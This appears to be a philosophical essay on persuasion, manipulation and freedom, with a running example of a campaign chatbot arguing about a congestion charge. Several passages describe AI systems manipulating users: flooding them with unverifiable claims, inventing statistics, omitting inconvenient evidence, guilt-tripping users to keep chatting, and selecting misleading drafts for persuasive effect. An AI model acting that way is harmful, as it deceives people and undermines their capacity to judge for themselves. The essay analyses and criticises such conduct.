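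## Whether an argument can violate its audience's freedom

In a letter of 1685, which opens *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), John Locke defended religious toleration partly on the ground that nobody can believe on command. He argued that a ruler's power consists only of outward force, which cannot make the mind believe anything. A ruler can seize a man's house to make him attend the official church, but the man will attend as a hypocrite. Locke wrote, "It is only Light and Evidence that can work a change in Mens Opinions." He thought rulers could still argue with their subjects, as anyone may, because "it is one thing to perswade, another to command".

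### Control over what people hear

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 with *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He granted that force can't convince anyone. But he observed that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, and never examine it. If they look into the controversy at all, they study only their own side and become more certain. Moderate penalties might get such people to listen to arguments they would otherwise ignore, and those arguments would then convince them. In this way, force could help "indirectly and at a distance". Proast ruled out torture, ruin and execution, partly because cruelty turns people against the religion of whoever inflicts it. He would not say exactly how much force was right, only that it should be enough to make a person of ordinary sense weigh the question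 carefully.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy*, Proast's idea also covers keeping people from hearing or reading things that would lead them astray. In *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), Proast reports Locke's reply that force of this kind helps only "by accident". That seems a weak answer, since a ruler who can reliably bring about the accident has a working method. A better objection is that the penalties would punish people for belonging to the wrong church even if they had studied both sides for years, and would spare conformists who had studied neither.

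The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron restated Proast's objection in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). He reads Locke as arguing that persecution cannot work, because force acts on the will and people do not change their beliefs at will. Persecutors can ignore this argument if they want public order rather than converts, or if they have found an indirect way to win converts, such as burning the other side's books. Waldron calls Locke's argument inadequate and unconvincing.

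Some of Locke's defenders think Waldron misread him. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* bases the argument on how badly victims react to persecution, not on any gap between the will and the understanding. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, also rejects Waldron's reading, and adds elsewhere that Locke abandoned this argument in his later letters but still had others. Two of the replies that the encyclopedia summarises would matter even if Waldron read Locke correctly. Richard Vernon argues that people want to hold the right beliefs and to hold them for the right reasons, so they would not consent to a system that let irrelevant pressures shape what they think. Alex Tuckness points out that a rule allowing rulers to use force for the true religion would apply to every ruler, including the many who are wrong about which religion is true. The same problem arises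 with persuaders, because both campaigns in a referendum on the congestion charge believe they are right, and a general permission to steer what voters hear "for the sake of the truth" would mostly help whichever campaign had more money.

Because the driver can't choose her beliefs, no campaign can order her to believe that the charge speeds up buses. But Proast's reply implies that this also leaves her exposed to anyone who controls what she hears. A campaign may be able to decide which cities she reads about, and she draws her conclusion from the evidence in front of her without deciding to, so whoever selects the evidence has a good deal of control over the conclusion. If she could choose her beliefs, she could at least refuse that conclusion.

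### Whether a good argument coerces

Locke treated argument as the alternative to force. Nozick suspected that it was another kind of force, and according to Reason magazine he refused to argue directly for his own positions because he thought that would be "coercive philosophy". His suspicion can be set out in three steps:

1. If someone changes you in a way that you could not have refused, they have violated your freedom.
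2. A person who follows a compelling argument cannot refuse to believe its conclusion.
3. Therefore, anyone who gives you a compelling argument violates your freedom.

Nozick joked that philosophers would really like arguments so powerful that they set up vibrations in the brain and killed anyone who rejected the conclusion. In practice, the penalty is being called irrational, which affects only what people *say* they believe. A debater who concedes a point to avoid looking foolish has given in to social pressure and may not have changed his mind. Nozick's complaint about colleagues who browbeat each other fits this case. But the three-step argument also has to cover a pupil who follows the proof that 17 is prime, perhaps alone with a book and under no pressure at all, and that seems much less objectionable.

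Nozick also described an alternative, which Schmidtz quotes, in which a book guides readers to a view without forcing them to accept anything, and they stop wherever they are not ready to go on. He asked readers to place his thoughts beside their own for a while, and admitted that his book did not live up to this ideal. One of his later observations casts doubt on the ideal itself. People who estimate a stranger's height as so many inches above five feet give lower answers, on average, than people who estimate it as so many inches below six feet. Nozick thought that approaching a subject through someone else's ideas has a similar effect, pulling even readers who disagree towards the author's view. If so, a gentle guide also changes people in ways they have not chosen, and they may find the change harder to notice. Readers can at least see where to object to an argument laid out in steps,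 but a driver has no premise to deny when a chatbot describes a pleasant morning on an uncrowded bus.

The weak step is the claim that changing someone's mind in a way they can't refuse violates their freedom. Suppose a friend phones a woman to tell her that the airline has cancelled her flight, and forwards the airline's message. She can't help believing it, but nobody would accuse the friend of violating her freedom. She has lost only the chance to go on believing something false, and she can now make other plans. A robber who says "Your money or your life" makes the victim's situation worse in order to control what the victim does, whereas the friend only told the woman what her situation already was.

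The woman's lack of choice does no harm here because her belief is responsive to reasons. She would not have believed her friend if the airline's website had shown the flight leaving on time. Habermas similarly held that an argument should win only through reasons the listener can judge for herself, in a phrase often translated as "the unforced force of the better argument". But he also required that everyone concerned be able to take part, question any claim and make claims of their own, without pressure from outside or inside the discussion.

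### Bad arguments that seem good

Habermas's phrase describes the better argument, but a worse one can feel the same to the person it persuades. Suppose the chatbot tells the driver that hospital admissions for asthma fell by 15% in the year after another city began charging drivers. The figure is accurate, but the chatbot leaves out that admissions fell just as much in similar cities with no charge. The driver concludes that the charge prevents asthma attacks.

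She has responded to a reason, since she would have concluded the opposite if the figure had been a 15% rise. But her belief doesn't depend on what the charge did. If the charge had done nothing for asthma, she would still have read about the 15% fall and believed the same thing. The reply to Nozick therefore shows only that the chatbot persuaded her through her own reasoning. It doesn't show whether the chatbot left her free to find out the truth.

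Not every bad argument violates its audience's freedom. A neighbour who sincerely made the same mistake about asthma would mislead her without interfering with her freedom. He could discover the mistake as easily as she could, and would presumably tell her. A campaign that knows about the other cities and keeps quiet is different, because it relies on her to reason well from evidence it has arranged. She can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate omission by how convincing the argument feels. It would help her to hear from someone who could point out that asthma fell everywhere that year.

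### What an arguer risks

Several American scholars of rhetoric and argument held that arguing includes giving the audience a chance to reply. In "Some Reflections on Argumentation" (1963), the philosopher Henry Johnstone held that people who choose to argue give up effective control over their audience and risk having it reject their argument or answer with a better one. On this view, someone who could secure agreement by hypnosis would not be arguing. In the early 1980s he added a rule of reciprocity, that arguers should use only devices they could in principle let the other person use too. Lying breaks this rule because a liar depends on the other person's honesty and trust.

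Douglas Ehninger went further in "Argument as Method" (1970). He thought arguers must put their own opinions at risk. He placed the "restrained partisan" between the neutral observer and what he called the naked persuader. The restrained partisan wants to win but accepts that he may be the one who has to change. In "Arguers as Lovers" (1972), Wayne Brockriede sorted arguers by their attitude to the other person. His "rapist" tries to overpower the other person, and his "seducer" wins agreement by charm or trickery, for instance by withholding evidence or quoting out of context. His "lover" wants an equal who can answer back, and is willing to be persuaded.

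A campaign's chatbot fails Ehninger's condition because its prompt fixes which side it argues for, and nothing the driver types can change the campaign's position. But it isn't obvious that her freedom depends on this. Barristers don't expect the other side to convert them, and a pupil who reads Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can't change Euclid's mind, but the proof doesn't make the pupil any less free. Ehninger seems to have described a good relationship between two people who disagree, which someone can lack without losing any freedom.

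Johnstone's requirement that the audience be able to answer comes closer. The chatbot formally satisfies it, since it invites objections and responds to all of them. It may even satisfy the rule of reciprocity, because the campaign wouldn't object if the driver also wrote 300 words at a time. But an equal right to answer is much less useful to her because she can't keep up. At 40 words a minute, she would need more than seven minutes to write one such message, while the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with debaters delivered messages of that length in under a second.

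### Whether trying to persuade is itself the wrong

Johnstone, Ehninger and Brockriede all assumed that people may try to change each other's minds if they do it properly. Sally Miller Gearhart denied this in "The Womanization of Rhetoric" (1979), writing that "any intent to persuade is an act of violence". She compared a change of mind to the hatching of an egg. Nobody can turn an egg into a chicken, but an egg with the potential to hatch will do so if someone keeps it warm. In her view, people could likewise provide the conditions in which others might change, without setting out to change them.

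Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin turned this into a method in "Beyond Persuasion" (1995). In what they called invitational rhetoric, speakers offer their own perspective, try to make it safe for others to do the same, and do not seek agreement. They based it on equality, every person's inherent worth, and people's right to decide how to live. They presented invitation as one option among several and, unlike Gearhart, did not condemn all persuasion.

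An obvious problem with Gearhart's essay is that it seems intended to persuade its readers. A more serious objection is that refusing to persuade people can also be disrespectful. If you think your brother is about to lose his savings to a swindler and you only offer your perspective, you treat his mistake as none of your business. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that trying to change people's minds on moral matters by giving them reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. In "The Uncivil Tongue" (2009), Nina Lozano-Reich and Dana Cloud object on political grounds that invitation presupposes an equality oppressed people do not have, and that they may need confrontation to be heard at all.

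The experiments give another reason to doubt that intent determines whether persuasion violates freedom. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to inform believers in conspiracy theories and not to persuade them, their belief fell about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade. If the audience reads the same facts and changes its mind to the same extent, removing the aim to persuade hasn't made it any freer. Intent is still a warning sign, because a persuader who has run out of good reasons has a motive to use bad ones or leave out inconvenient figures, while someone who only wants to inform can stop. So the driver has good reason to ask what a chatbot's operator wants, even though the answer doesn't settle whether the chatbot has wronged her.

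### When good reasons intrude

People can also object to being given reasons that are accurate, relevant and complete. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can be paternalism, which usually means interfering with people for their own good. This happens when the persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's ability to reason or decide, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in a matter that is that person's to deal with.

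Suppose a man tells his family that he is thinking of training as a nurse. Within an hour, his sister sends him four pages about night shifts, back injuries and pay. Everything in them is true, and she wrote them because she doubts he would think of these things himself. He may be grateful, but he may also feel that she has taken over a decision he was entitled to work through at his own pace, and that she thinks he can't do that himself.

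Philosophers who accept that such a message can be wrong disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* attributes to Tsai the view that it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if the brother had asked for no advice and his sister, who has complete confidence in him, sent the four pages because she enjoys an argument. She did not distrust him, but she still ignored what he wanted. This case favours the second explanation, although distrust surely makes the wrong worse when it is present. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic. Roughly, the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry to improve that person's beliefs or understanding, regardless of the effect on their health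 or income.

Most campaign chatbots are not paternalistic in either sense, since a campaign that texts the driver wants her vote and isn't trying to improve her. A health service's chatbot that brings up smoking whenever a user mentions a cough would be a better example of paternalism. The explanation based on a person's will covers more cases. The driver who asks a chatbot for the best case for the congestion charge has invited the reasons, and people who signed up for survey experiments also invited them, though more loosely. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had invited arguments from people, but not from researchers' software.

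Even where Tsai's conditions hold, the complaint is about respect. The brother can delete the message, or read it and still become a nurse. Giving someone good reasons can therefore wrong them without making their belief less free. A persuader who avoids all disrespect could also leave someone unable to find out that the reasons they were given were bad.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

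The AI in the contests with human persuaders made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. In that time the driver also has to read the surrounding text, think about the claim and type her replies. If she took two minutes to check each claim, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the conversation.

She could check a sample. Suppose that 11 of the 37 claims are inaccurate. This is about 30%, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for a maximally persuasive AI. If she picks five claims at random, the chance that at least one of them is inaccurate is

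$$1 - \frac{\binom{26}{5}}{\binom{37}{5}} \approx 0.85$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick five of the 26 accurate claims, divided by the number of ways to pick any five of the 37. So in ten minutes of checking she would probably learn that the chatbot makes mistakes, but not which of the other 32 claims are wrong. The error she found might be trivial, such as a wrong date. Even checking every claim would not reveal what the chatbot had left out, and she would find that the asthma figure was accurate.

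If she doesn't check the 37 pieces of evidence, she is probably taking the chatbot's word for most of them. Philosophers call this deference, and it isn't inherently unfree. People defer to doctors and railway timetables, and someone who insisted on verifying everything would know very little. Deference can also respond to reasons, though the reasons are about the source rather than the subject. A patient who knows nothing about kidneys can notice that her doctor's last two diagnoses were wrong and go to another doctor. Her trust is responsive if it would weaken when the source became less reliable.

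By that standard, the people in the contests were not deferring well, since they mostly failed to notice when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude could compare its advice with something they already knew. People without such knowledge can't tell from a fluent, specific, well-organised answer whether its source was careful.

The driver may not know that she is deferring, either. A patient who follows her doctor's advice would say so if asked. After 37 claims, the driver would more likely say that she had looked at the evidence, and list some of it. A person who thinks she has reached her own conclusion sees no need to ask whether her source deserves her trust or whose side it is on, as she could if she knew she was relying on it. Deference seems to threaten autonomy mostly when a person takes another's word and thinks she has assessed the evidence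 herself.

Voters have always taken most of their facts from newspapers and parties that they couldn't check, which is a reason not to hold chatbots to a standard that no other source has met. But a newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, so a rival paper or an expert can point out a mistake the next day. When the 37 claims appear in a private conversation, the driver may be the only person who ever reads them.

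### Time, leaving, checking and the other side

Extra time helps people most with objections they could think of on their own. Given an evening, the driver may think of a question about the asthma figure, such as whether that winter was unusually mild, but the time won't help her with facts she has never come across. We can't tell from the contest with a slowed-down AI how much such pauses matter, because the AI's replies were also shorter.

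Being able to leave protects people from pressure and from reasons they did not ask for, so it answers much of Nozick's worry about browbeating and Tsai's about intrusion. But leaving doesn't undo beliefs already formed, so a person persuaded by false reasons still believes them after she closes the window.

She can catch falsehoods by checking claims against an independent source. A second chatbot from the same developer may repeat the first one's errors. Since she can't check 37 claims, it matters a good deal whether the persuader names its sources, puts its central claims first, and makes no more claims than she could reasonably check.

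Hearing from the other side is the only one of the four remedies that doesn't require the driver to know already what is missing. An opponent of the charge has every reason to discover and point out that asthma also fell elsewhere. Opponents can also reduce the burden of checking, because if each side attacks the other's weakest claims, the driver can concentrate on the few that remain in dispute. This remedy isn't reliable, though. Two chatbots with opposite prompts could leave her with 74 claims to check instead of 37, and both sides may share an error or avoid the same awkward fact.

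Proast also wanted people to hear the other side, and proposed to penalise them until they did. But being able to correct a belief is different from being required to. A driver who has a free evening and knows where to look may be careless about congestion charges if she watches football instead, but nobody has taken away her freedom to find out. A driver who would have looked if she had known there was another side to the asthma figure has a stronger case that her freedom was violated.

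## Criteria for telling persuasion from manipulation

The driver who never learned that asthma also fell in cities without a charge may say that the campaign manipulated her. If manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor legitimate persuasion, she is right only if the campaign's method was illegitimate, and the campaign could reply that every advocate leaves things out. Settling this requires a criterion for which methods are illegitimate. Philosophers have proposed several, and they usually test them on examples. A proposal fails if it excludes something that nearly everyone calls manipulation, or includes something that nearly everyone finds innocent. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) warn in *Online manipulation* that the philosophers who judge these examples may have unusual intuitions, since they mostly come from rich Western societies.

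### Bypassing reason

One intuitive view is that rational persuasion works through people's reasoning, while manipulation bypasses it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example of manipulation if, as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could make cinema-goers buy a cola. Writers on AI still often describe manipulation this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, hiding the persuader's intentions or using people's vulnerabilities to get past deliberate scrutiny.

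Very little of what people call manipulation bypasses reasoning completely. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes scripture to win religious voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him, so his plan depends on their reasoning. A broader definition of manipulation, as any influence that isn't itself a reason, would cover too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may move a smoker who already knows the risks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such pictures aren't obviously manipulative.

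Many philosophers hold that manipulators either bypass reasoning or subvert it. Gorin tries increasingly broad meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each. In one, a doctor thinks a treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient who wants it. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% don't, and she decides against it. He exploited a weakness her reasoning already had rather than causing a panic that stopped her thinking, so "subvert" must also cover exploiting such weaknesses.

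In another case, a man who stands to inherit from his cousin knows that the cousin would see no reason to live if God did not exist. The man presents the best arguments for atheism. The cousin thinks them over carefully and ends his life. The cousin reasoned well from his own beliefs, but a defender can still say that the cousin acted on a bad reason, because he was wrong to think that a life without God is pointless.

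Gorin has another case that rules out this reply. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he persuaded you of was true, and you had good reasons to believe it. Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating you, and if you later read about the plan in his diary, you would probably agree.

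One could reply that he was only preparing to manipulate you, as a burglar who studies your locks hasn't yet burgled you. But if a chatbot's owner had it give people accurate help for a year so that they would believe what it said about an election, it would seem odd to say that nothing was wrong until election week. If Gorin is right, a person can manipulate others with nothing but good reasons, so we can't always detect manipulation by asking whether the victim reasoned well.

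### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the decision. Shakespeare's Iago, the classic example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him unjustifiably jealous.

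Trickery in this sense is broader than deception. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses a 1964 American campaign advert that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater might start a war. People often cite the advert as manipulation, though it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. It would still be trickery if the makers wanted viewers to be more afraid than the makers thought reasonable.

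Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the manipulator's own standards determine whether a belief or emotion counts as faulty, much as a liar has to disbelieve what he says. A neighbour who misreads the asthma figure and passes it on in good faith is therefore not manipulating the driver, while a campaign that knowingly passes on the same error is. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer to ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. Their version could also cover a fanatic who spreads panic that he wrongly thinks is justified.

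Either version has more trouble with tactics that rely on pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat the meal or he will hurt himself. She may understand the situation perfectly. Noggle has since argued that people who give in to pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. That fits a parent who thinks a teenager shouldn't have a new phone but buys one to stop the nagging. It fits the wife less well, since she may correctly judge that eating a bad meal is better than risking that her husband hurts himself.

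### Pressure short of coercion

In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, and he could refuse, but it would be awkward. The case suggests a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation in between.

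When a user wants to end a conversation, a companion chatbot could put this kind of pressure on her by writing that it will be lonely without her. El-Sayed and colleagues list expressions of emotional dependence among the ways AI systems can build a bond with users. The message is also a trick if the chatbot has no feelings, but a user who knows this may still feel the pressure.

Pressure can't account for all manipulation, because Iago puts hardly any on Othello, and a campaign that invents bus times puts none on the driver. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This two-part definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why a lie about buses and a threat to sulk both count as manipulation.

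### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In a fuller version that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the manipulator also targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. The definition suits online services well. For example, a shopping app might detect that a customer buys things she regrets when she is tired, and save its offers for midnight. She sees the offers but doesn't know why they arrive then. On this definition, manipulation could undermine autonomy because people can't assess an influence they don't know about.

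Guilt trips are the usual example of manipulation that the target notices. A father who wants his adult son to visit may remind him who raised him and wonder aloud how long he himself has left to live. The son can see what his father is doing, feel guilty anyway and book a flight. Jongepier and Klenk add that people complain about manipulative adverts while looking at them, which would make no sense if manipulation had to go unnoticed.

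Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a phone doesn't hide the intention to get one. A better reply is that people can know about an influence in general without noticing it at the time. Someone may be able to explain how a video service keeps her watching and still not think of it when the next episode starts. Similarly, the driver may learn from a disclosure label that an AI wrote a message, and even that the message is meant to persuade her, without learning which facts the AI left out.

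### Indifference to reasons

In all the counterexamples so far, the manipulator chooses whatever method works, and Klenk defines manipulation this way. Persuaders who aren't manipulating choose a method because it helps other people see what reasons they have, and would choose another if it didn't. Manipulators don't care whether the method does this, though they may still give good reasons when that is the most effective way to get what they want. For example, a politician who doesn't care about the environment may argue well for protecting it because voters care about it.

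Guilt trips, nagging and invented statistics all count as manipulation under this definition, whether or not they are hidden. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk also explains how people can manipulate others without planning to. Someone who sulks until he gets his way may have no plan and may simply not care how he gets it.

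Klenk doesn't require persuaders to care about the audience's goals. In his example, an advertiser who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't be manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care what passers-by want from life. But suppose the advertiser tested the poster against a catchy jingle and chose the poster only because it sold more. Klenk's definition seems to make him a manipulator, although his readers see exactly what an honest advertiser would have shown them. It seems more natural to criticise the advertiser's character than to say that he manipulated his readers.

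Klenk also counts an action as manipulative if the chosen method would not reveal reasons to the audience. Taken literally, this would make the neighbour a manipulator when he passes on the asthma figure in good faith, however much he cares about giving the driver good reasons. Klenk probably doesn't intend this, since he describes manipulation as a lack of care.

### Whether one definition is needed

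The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), doubts that any single definition will cover every case of manipulation. He first sets aside coercion, which usually happens in the open, and then lies and deception. Deceivers intentionally cause false beliefs, and they can do so without saying anything false. In one of his examples, a seller tells a naïve buyer that a house has needed no repairs in ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months.

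Sunstein then lists eight cases for readers to judge. They include a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" but leaves out $90 of fees, a city that makes clean energy the default but lets customers opt out, and an attack advert that sets accurate quotations, taken out of context, to terrifying music. He offers two accounts of manipulation in the book, and intends the definitions in his opening chapter to cover an important set of cases, but not all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also proposes a legal right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

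This approach is sensible for lawmakers, who can act against hidden fees without deciding whether flirting is manipulative. It is less helpful to the driver, because one-sided facts and tailored arguments are borderline cases, where an approximate definition gives the least guidance. Shlomo Cohen, in another book from 2025, argues that there is no sharp border. On his view, influence is more or less manipulative depending on how much it exploits weaknesses, lacks transparency or has other such features, none of which is essential.

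### When manipulation is wrong

Sunstein defines manipulation before he asks whether it is wrong, and most philosophers do the same. Allen Wood gives a good reason for this. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, calling a chatbot manipulative would not explain what was wrong with it. Separating the two questions also allows for cases where manipulation seems justified, as when an interrogator plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb.

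Many philosophers regard manipulation as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator did the right thing, but an honest method would have been better if one had been available. Others think manipulation sometimes doesn't count against an action at all, as when a footballer feints left and runs right.

The usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. In a 2005 article, Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with it. She argues that manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation and deception, since they are common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage with behaviour that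 we could fairly call manipulative.

Her first argument works only if being autonomous means little more than making one's own choices. If it means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of the reasons, someone who gives the driver invented bus times has damaged her autonomy, even though she still decides how to vote. The second argument is more troubling, but it applies better to flirting than to political campaigns. Two people who flirt usually know roughly what the other is doing, and either can respond in kind or stop, whereas the driver may not know that she is being manipulated.

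Autonomy still may not fully explain what is wrong with manipulation. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has arguably protected her autonomy, yet an honest way of helping would have been better. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which may be what is wrong with his method. Massimo Renzo adds that they use the person's own capacity to reason for ends they have chosen for her. This applies even when those ends are good for her, which would explain why Gorin's man with the diary seems to wrong someone he gave only good advice.

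### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues wanted definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation that AI developers could apply to what a model writes. Both definitions cover text that is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, and neither mentions the intent of the model or anyone else. The text is rationally persuasive if it influences the person with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

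They allow emotion in rational persuasion, because feelings can carry relevant information, but they exclude arguments that the audience can't follow. If a chatbot answers the driver with a valid argument in the jargon of transport economics, and she gives in because it sounds expert, they would regard the argument as closer to manipulation in disguise. So although the definition is meant for judging text, the result depends partly on who is reading.

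They use the same definitions to distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Only manipulation causes process harm, but manipulation and persuasion with sound reasons can both cause outcome harm. If the chatbot invents the bus times and the charge turns out to suit the driver, she has suffered only process harm. Someone who develops an eating disorder after the chatbot persuades him with sound reasons to eat more healthily has suffered only outcome harm.

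El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight, and a developer can't know in advance who will ask. They also expect that reducing manipulation will prevent many bad outcomes, because people tend to choose badly when manipulation has impaired their thinking.

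In nine later studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting how often the model used manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by how much more people changed their beliefs and behaviour than a comparison group who read information cards. More frequent manipulation did not consistently go with larger changes, so a developer who halves the guilt trips in a model's messages can't assume that this halves the model's influence. The outcome measure is also only a rough guide to harm, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

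### Whether an AI has to mean it

Marcia Baron argues that manipulation involves some intention. Her example is someone who apologises for manipulating you but adds that he didn't mean to and didn't realise he was doing it. You would probably find the apology strange. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of this idea. On the weaker version, only something that can have intentions can manipulate. On the stronger one, the manipulator also needs a particular intention, such as Noggle's intention to induce a faulty belief. If language models have no intentions, they can't manipulate anyone on either version. They would only be tools, and we would have to look for the intention in the people who use or build them.

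The intent to manipulate is easy to find when a campaign tells its chatbot to invent statistics, as it might print them in a leaflet. But a campaign may ask only for results, and the model may produce a guilt trip without being told to. Baron's requirement of intent covers some of these cases, because she thinks it is enough that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. A campaign seems to meet this condition if it has good reason to expect false claims from its chatbot and never reads the transcripts.

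Sometimes the developer is reckless. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, a scoring program chose the draft reply predicted to change the person's opinion most. If a misleading draft gets the highest score, the chatbot sends it, even if nobody wanted a misleading reply. The campaign that rents the chatbot may not know how replies are chosen, and the developer may know nothing about the campaign, so each can assume that the other is checking for misleading replies.

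We should look for indifference in how the system selects its messages, because a machine's lack of concern for reasons isn't enough to make it manipulative. A ticket machine doesn't care whether passengers have good reasons to believe its train times, but it isn't manipulating them. Looking at selection would also let researchers try Klenk's test, and he himself suggests that they could model manipulation in terms of cause and effect. They could give the scoring program pairs of equally convincing drafts, one with accurate evidence and one with invented evidence, and see whether it scores the accurate one higher. If it doesn't, the system is indifferent in the relevant sense, whatever is going on inside it.

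A system that regularly leaves people with badly founded beliefs seems to manipulate them only if it produces its messages because of their effect on people. Without this condition, a criterion that requires neither intention nor indifference seems too broad, because it would cover a station clock that runs slow. The clock misleads passengers every day, but it doesn't run slow because that makes them miss their trains. A chatbot trained on what changes minds, however, may keep producing misleading replies because they work on people. Philosophers who want to reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with minds could call this something else, but the people misled would have the same complaint and the developer would have the same reason to retrain the model.

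### Six messages about the congestion charge

Suppose the campaign for the charge is choosing among six messages to the driver. Each is calm and comes openly from the campaign unless described otherwise.

1. **Sound argument.** It gives accurate evidence that the charge would speed up buses, says what drivers would pay, and draws a conclusion that follows.
2. **One-sided evidence.** It truthfully reports that buses in another city got faster, but leaves out that traffic got worse just outside the charging zone.
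3. **Flood of claims.** It makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, far more than she can check.
4. **Tailored claims.** The campaign has learned that she cares about fairness, so it tells her, truthfully, that most low-paid workers in her city travel by bus.
5. **Fabricated statistic.** It gives an invented figure for bus times.
6. **Hidden persuader.** It contains the same argument as the first message, but the campaign signs it with the name of a neighbour who doesn't exist.

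The table shows whether each message is manipulation under each account. The last column uses El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

| Message | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference | Exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No: she weighs the evidence | No: the campaign believes what it tells her | No: she can disagree at no cost | No: she sees the reasons and the source | Yes, if a bad argument would have done just as well for the campaign | No, if she can follow it |
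| One-sided evidence | Disputed: she reasons well from evidence chosen to steer her | Yes, if the campaign thinks the missing fact matters | No: nothing pushes her to agree | Yes, if she couldn't easily discover the omission | Probably: the campaign seems to have chosen facts for effect | Yes, if the omission is likely to distort her decision |
| Flood of claims | Yes, if she stops weighing claims and goes by their number | Yes, if the campaign wants her to mistake quantity for strength | Possibly, if she agrees just to end it | Partly: she sees the claims but may miss their combined effect | Yes, if the campaign makes so many only because it works | Yes, if it relies on "many claims, so a strong case" |
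| Tailored claims | No: fairness is a reason she accepts | No, if the campaign also thinks fairness relevant | No, unless it shames her | Yes, if she doesn't know about the tailoring | Depends on whether the campaign tailors to inform her or only to win | No: the claims are true and relevant |
| Fabricated statistic | Disputed: she reasons, but from a falsehood | Yes, if the sender knows it is false | No: a false figure isn't a threat | Yes: she can't see that it is invented | Yes: it shows her no real reason | Yes: it misrepresents the facts |
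| Hidden persuader | No, if the argument alone convinces her | Yes about the sender, no about the charge | No, unless she wants to please a neighbour | Yes: she doesn't know who is influencing her | Yes for the false name, perhaps not for the argument | Yes, if the name is likely to distort her decision |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the fabricated statistic. The pressure account is the exception, though its defenders mostly don't claim that it covers every case. The accounts agree less when a language model makes up the figure and nobody at the campaign knows. Nobody has then tried to give the driver a false belief, so under Noggle's definition nobody has tricked her, but El-Sayed and colleagues would still call the message manipulative. When language models invent figures, it probably often happens this way, without the campaign knowing.

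The accounts differ more sharply over the hidden persuader, although the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The driver formed her view of the charge for good reasons, but she also formed a false belief about who was talking to her, which she might have used to decide how hard to question the argument. Someone who looks only at her view of the charge will find nothing wrong. Someone who looks at how the campaign treated her will object that it posed as a neighbour, which may have been unfair to her even if everything it said about the buses was true.

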